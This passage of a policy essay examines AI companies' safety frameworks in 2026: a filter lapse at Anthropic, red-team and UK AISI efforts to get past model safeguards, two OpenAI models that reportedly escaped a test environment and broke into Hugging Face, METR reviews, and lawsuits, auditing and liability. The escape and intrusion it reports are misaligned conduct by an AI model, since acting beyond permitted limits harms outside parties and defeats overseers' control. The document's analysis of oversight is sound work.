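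No one could have found this gap between policy and practice by reading the policy. Anthropic also missed it in its February 2026 risk report. The company disclosed the gap in August and raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

To check whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had one of them search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

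The lapse accidentally tested what happens without filters, but the result is less reassuring than it seems. Even if the search would have caught every case, finding none among 50,000 people rules out only rates above 3 in 50,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, as many as 600 of 10 million users could seek serious help with a weapon. Contractors doing paid work also differ from the public, and a determined attacker might have worded the questions carefully enough to escape the search.

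After finding the lapse, Anthropic thought it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about. It said it was disclosing the lapse partly so that other developers would check for the same one. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked.

### Are safeguards harder to beat?

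Outsiders can measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard, even though they can't count the attacks it prevents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested several companies' systems for years. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but that some newer systems took them hours when older ones had taken minutes. Safeguards improved unevenly, with some of the largest gains against biological misuse.

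This is probably the best evidence that safeguards have improved, because the testers don't work for the companies. It is still a proxy, since safeguards that make an amateur give up after an hour might not stop a patient, experienced group. The trend also doesn't show that frameworks caused the improvement, because companies would have learned to build better filters anyway.

The result also depends on who does the testing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for general methods of getting past its cyber filter. They found six that worked fully, or one for every 229 hours. The British institute found a general method in about 10 hours. However, that method worked only with repeated attempts, and the two groups measured success differently. A company could make its filter look much harder to beat by publishing only the first figure. OpenAI published both, decided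 that the flaws its testers had found were no reason to delay the release, and promised to fix them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Filters like these protect against misuse by users, but in July 2026 the danger came from OpenAI's own tests. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

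OpenAI's framework classes a model's abilities of this sort as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met this definition on a plain reading. But he also thought this was arguable, because another part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that those used against Hugging Face qualified.

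OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The threshold was meant for incidents like this one, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether it applied.

The break-in also reopened the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no extra safeguards because it couldn't work independently for long. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days. This shows how quickly the exception stopped applying and how risky it was to rely on it without a good test for autonomy, though it doesn't prove OpenAI was wrong about the earlier, less capable model.

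We don't know whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. In February, OpenAI checked its models' internal activity only after it had happened, which can reveal a break-in but not stop one. If OpenAI was still working that way in July, that would help explain why Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own tests.

Outsiders found it harder to misuse some models, and the frameworks probably contributed something to that change. But models also did more damage without anyone misusing them, which the frameworks did not prevent.

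### Who acts on a failure?

METR has more access to Anthropic's private data than almost any other outsider, and its work shows what a reviewer without formal power can achieve. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

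The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress. In its November review, METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which gave readers a reason to doubt the reassuring wording. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

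On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but so may the filing itself, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do more analysis, but not to slow down.

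Governments can impose heavier consequences. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, even though the state had not regarded the attack as a reportable incident under SB 53. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A safety framework could be used against a company in a case like this, because a company that has published a description of a danger will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. This gives companies a good reason to take the dangers they describe seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to leave dangers out of the next version.

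The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It can act against deceptive business practices, so it could treat a safety promise much like any other product claim, although a vague promise would be hard to enforce. Neither the lawsuit nor the inquiry has produced a ruling yet, and both began only after something had gone wrong.

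### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The companies that signed the White House accord must hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody has settled who qualifies. METR's recent work for Anthropic shows that even a respected evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a disaster by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR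 (2026) also drafted a summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had the chance to edit before METR approved the final text.

| METR's work | Published | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on misalignment | 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration | 5 November 2026 | Extensive private data | Removed most of the most informative evidence |
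| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | The model and some information from Anthropic | Could edit it before METR approved it |

Anthropic doesn't seem to have suppressed any conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of theirs, and METR was free to publish its main findings about risk. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's first risk report in May, accepting its conclusion about automated research but finding the evidence inadequate. Still, readers of the acceleration assessment have to take much of it on trust, as they would if Anthropic had written it.

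Payment is the more familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them, and the Future of Life Institute's experts noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. METR tested Mythos under an unpaid agreement. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and a company that disliked its findings could choose a different evaluator next time.

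Some critics also have relevant connections. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts who graded OpenAI for the index, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. Her grades may still be fair, but an AI company could reasonably object to her as its auditor.

Licensing would be one way to decide who qualifies as an evaluator. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a draft law that Anthropic had circulated in Congress didn't require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Few people know how to evaluate advanced models, so strict licensing could leave too few evaluators, but without any licensing, a company could choose the least demanding one.

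### Licensed regulators and liability

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would give private bodies a bigger role than auditing. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private firms to regulate AI companies if they could show that their methods can achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, but could choose which one. The government would check how the regulators' clients perform and could take away a regulator's licence if they did badly.

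A company that writes its own framework chooses both the goal and the method, and this arrangement would take away both choices. The regulators could also change their methods as quickly as the technology changed.

Pooling several companies under one regulator would also make results easier to measure. Suppose a company's agents break into outside systems twice in an average year. In any one year, it has about a 14% chance of four or more break-ins through bad luck alone, so a doubling is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. If a regulator has five such clients, they will average ten break-ins a year between them, and the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.3% if the break-ins are independent. If the total did reach 20, the government could be fairly confident that something had gone wrong.

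AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as factories might choose the most lenient auditor. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a regulator strict, but this works only if the government is willing to revoke licences and can measure regulators' results. It could probably do so for break-ins, but it would have the same problem as everyone else with catastrophes, so a lenient regulator might keep its licence for decades. Gallagher, who favours a similar system, adds that the White House was moving in the opposite direction in March 2026, when it proposed overriding state AI laws without any federal requirements for frameworks or independent checks.

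Congress could also make developers liable for the harm itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would do this for models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could seek compensation because OpenAI's agents broke in. OpenAI's test records and certificates would presumably matter less than they do in California's lawsuit, which is about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would also be free to choose how to prevent another break-in, and would have a financial reason to find a method that worked.

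Liability is better suited to break-ins than to catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, and a company that expected to pay for every incident might be slower to report one. The clause, as Transformer describes it, covers what models do unintentionally, so it might not apply when a person deliberately uses one to make a weapon. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start if Congress passed it.
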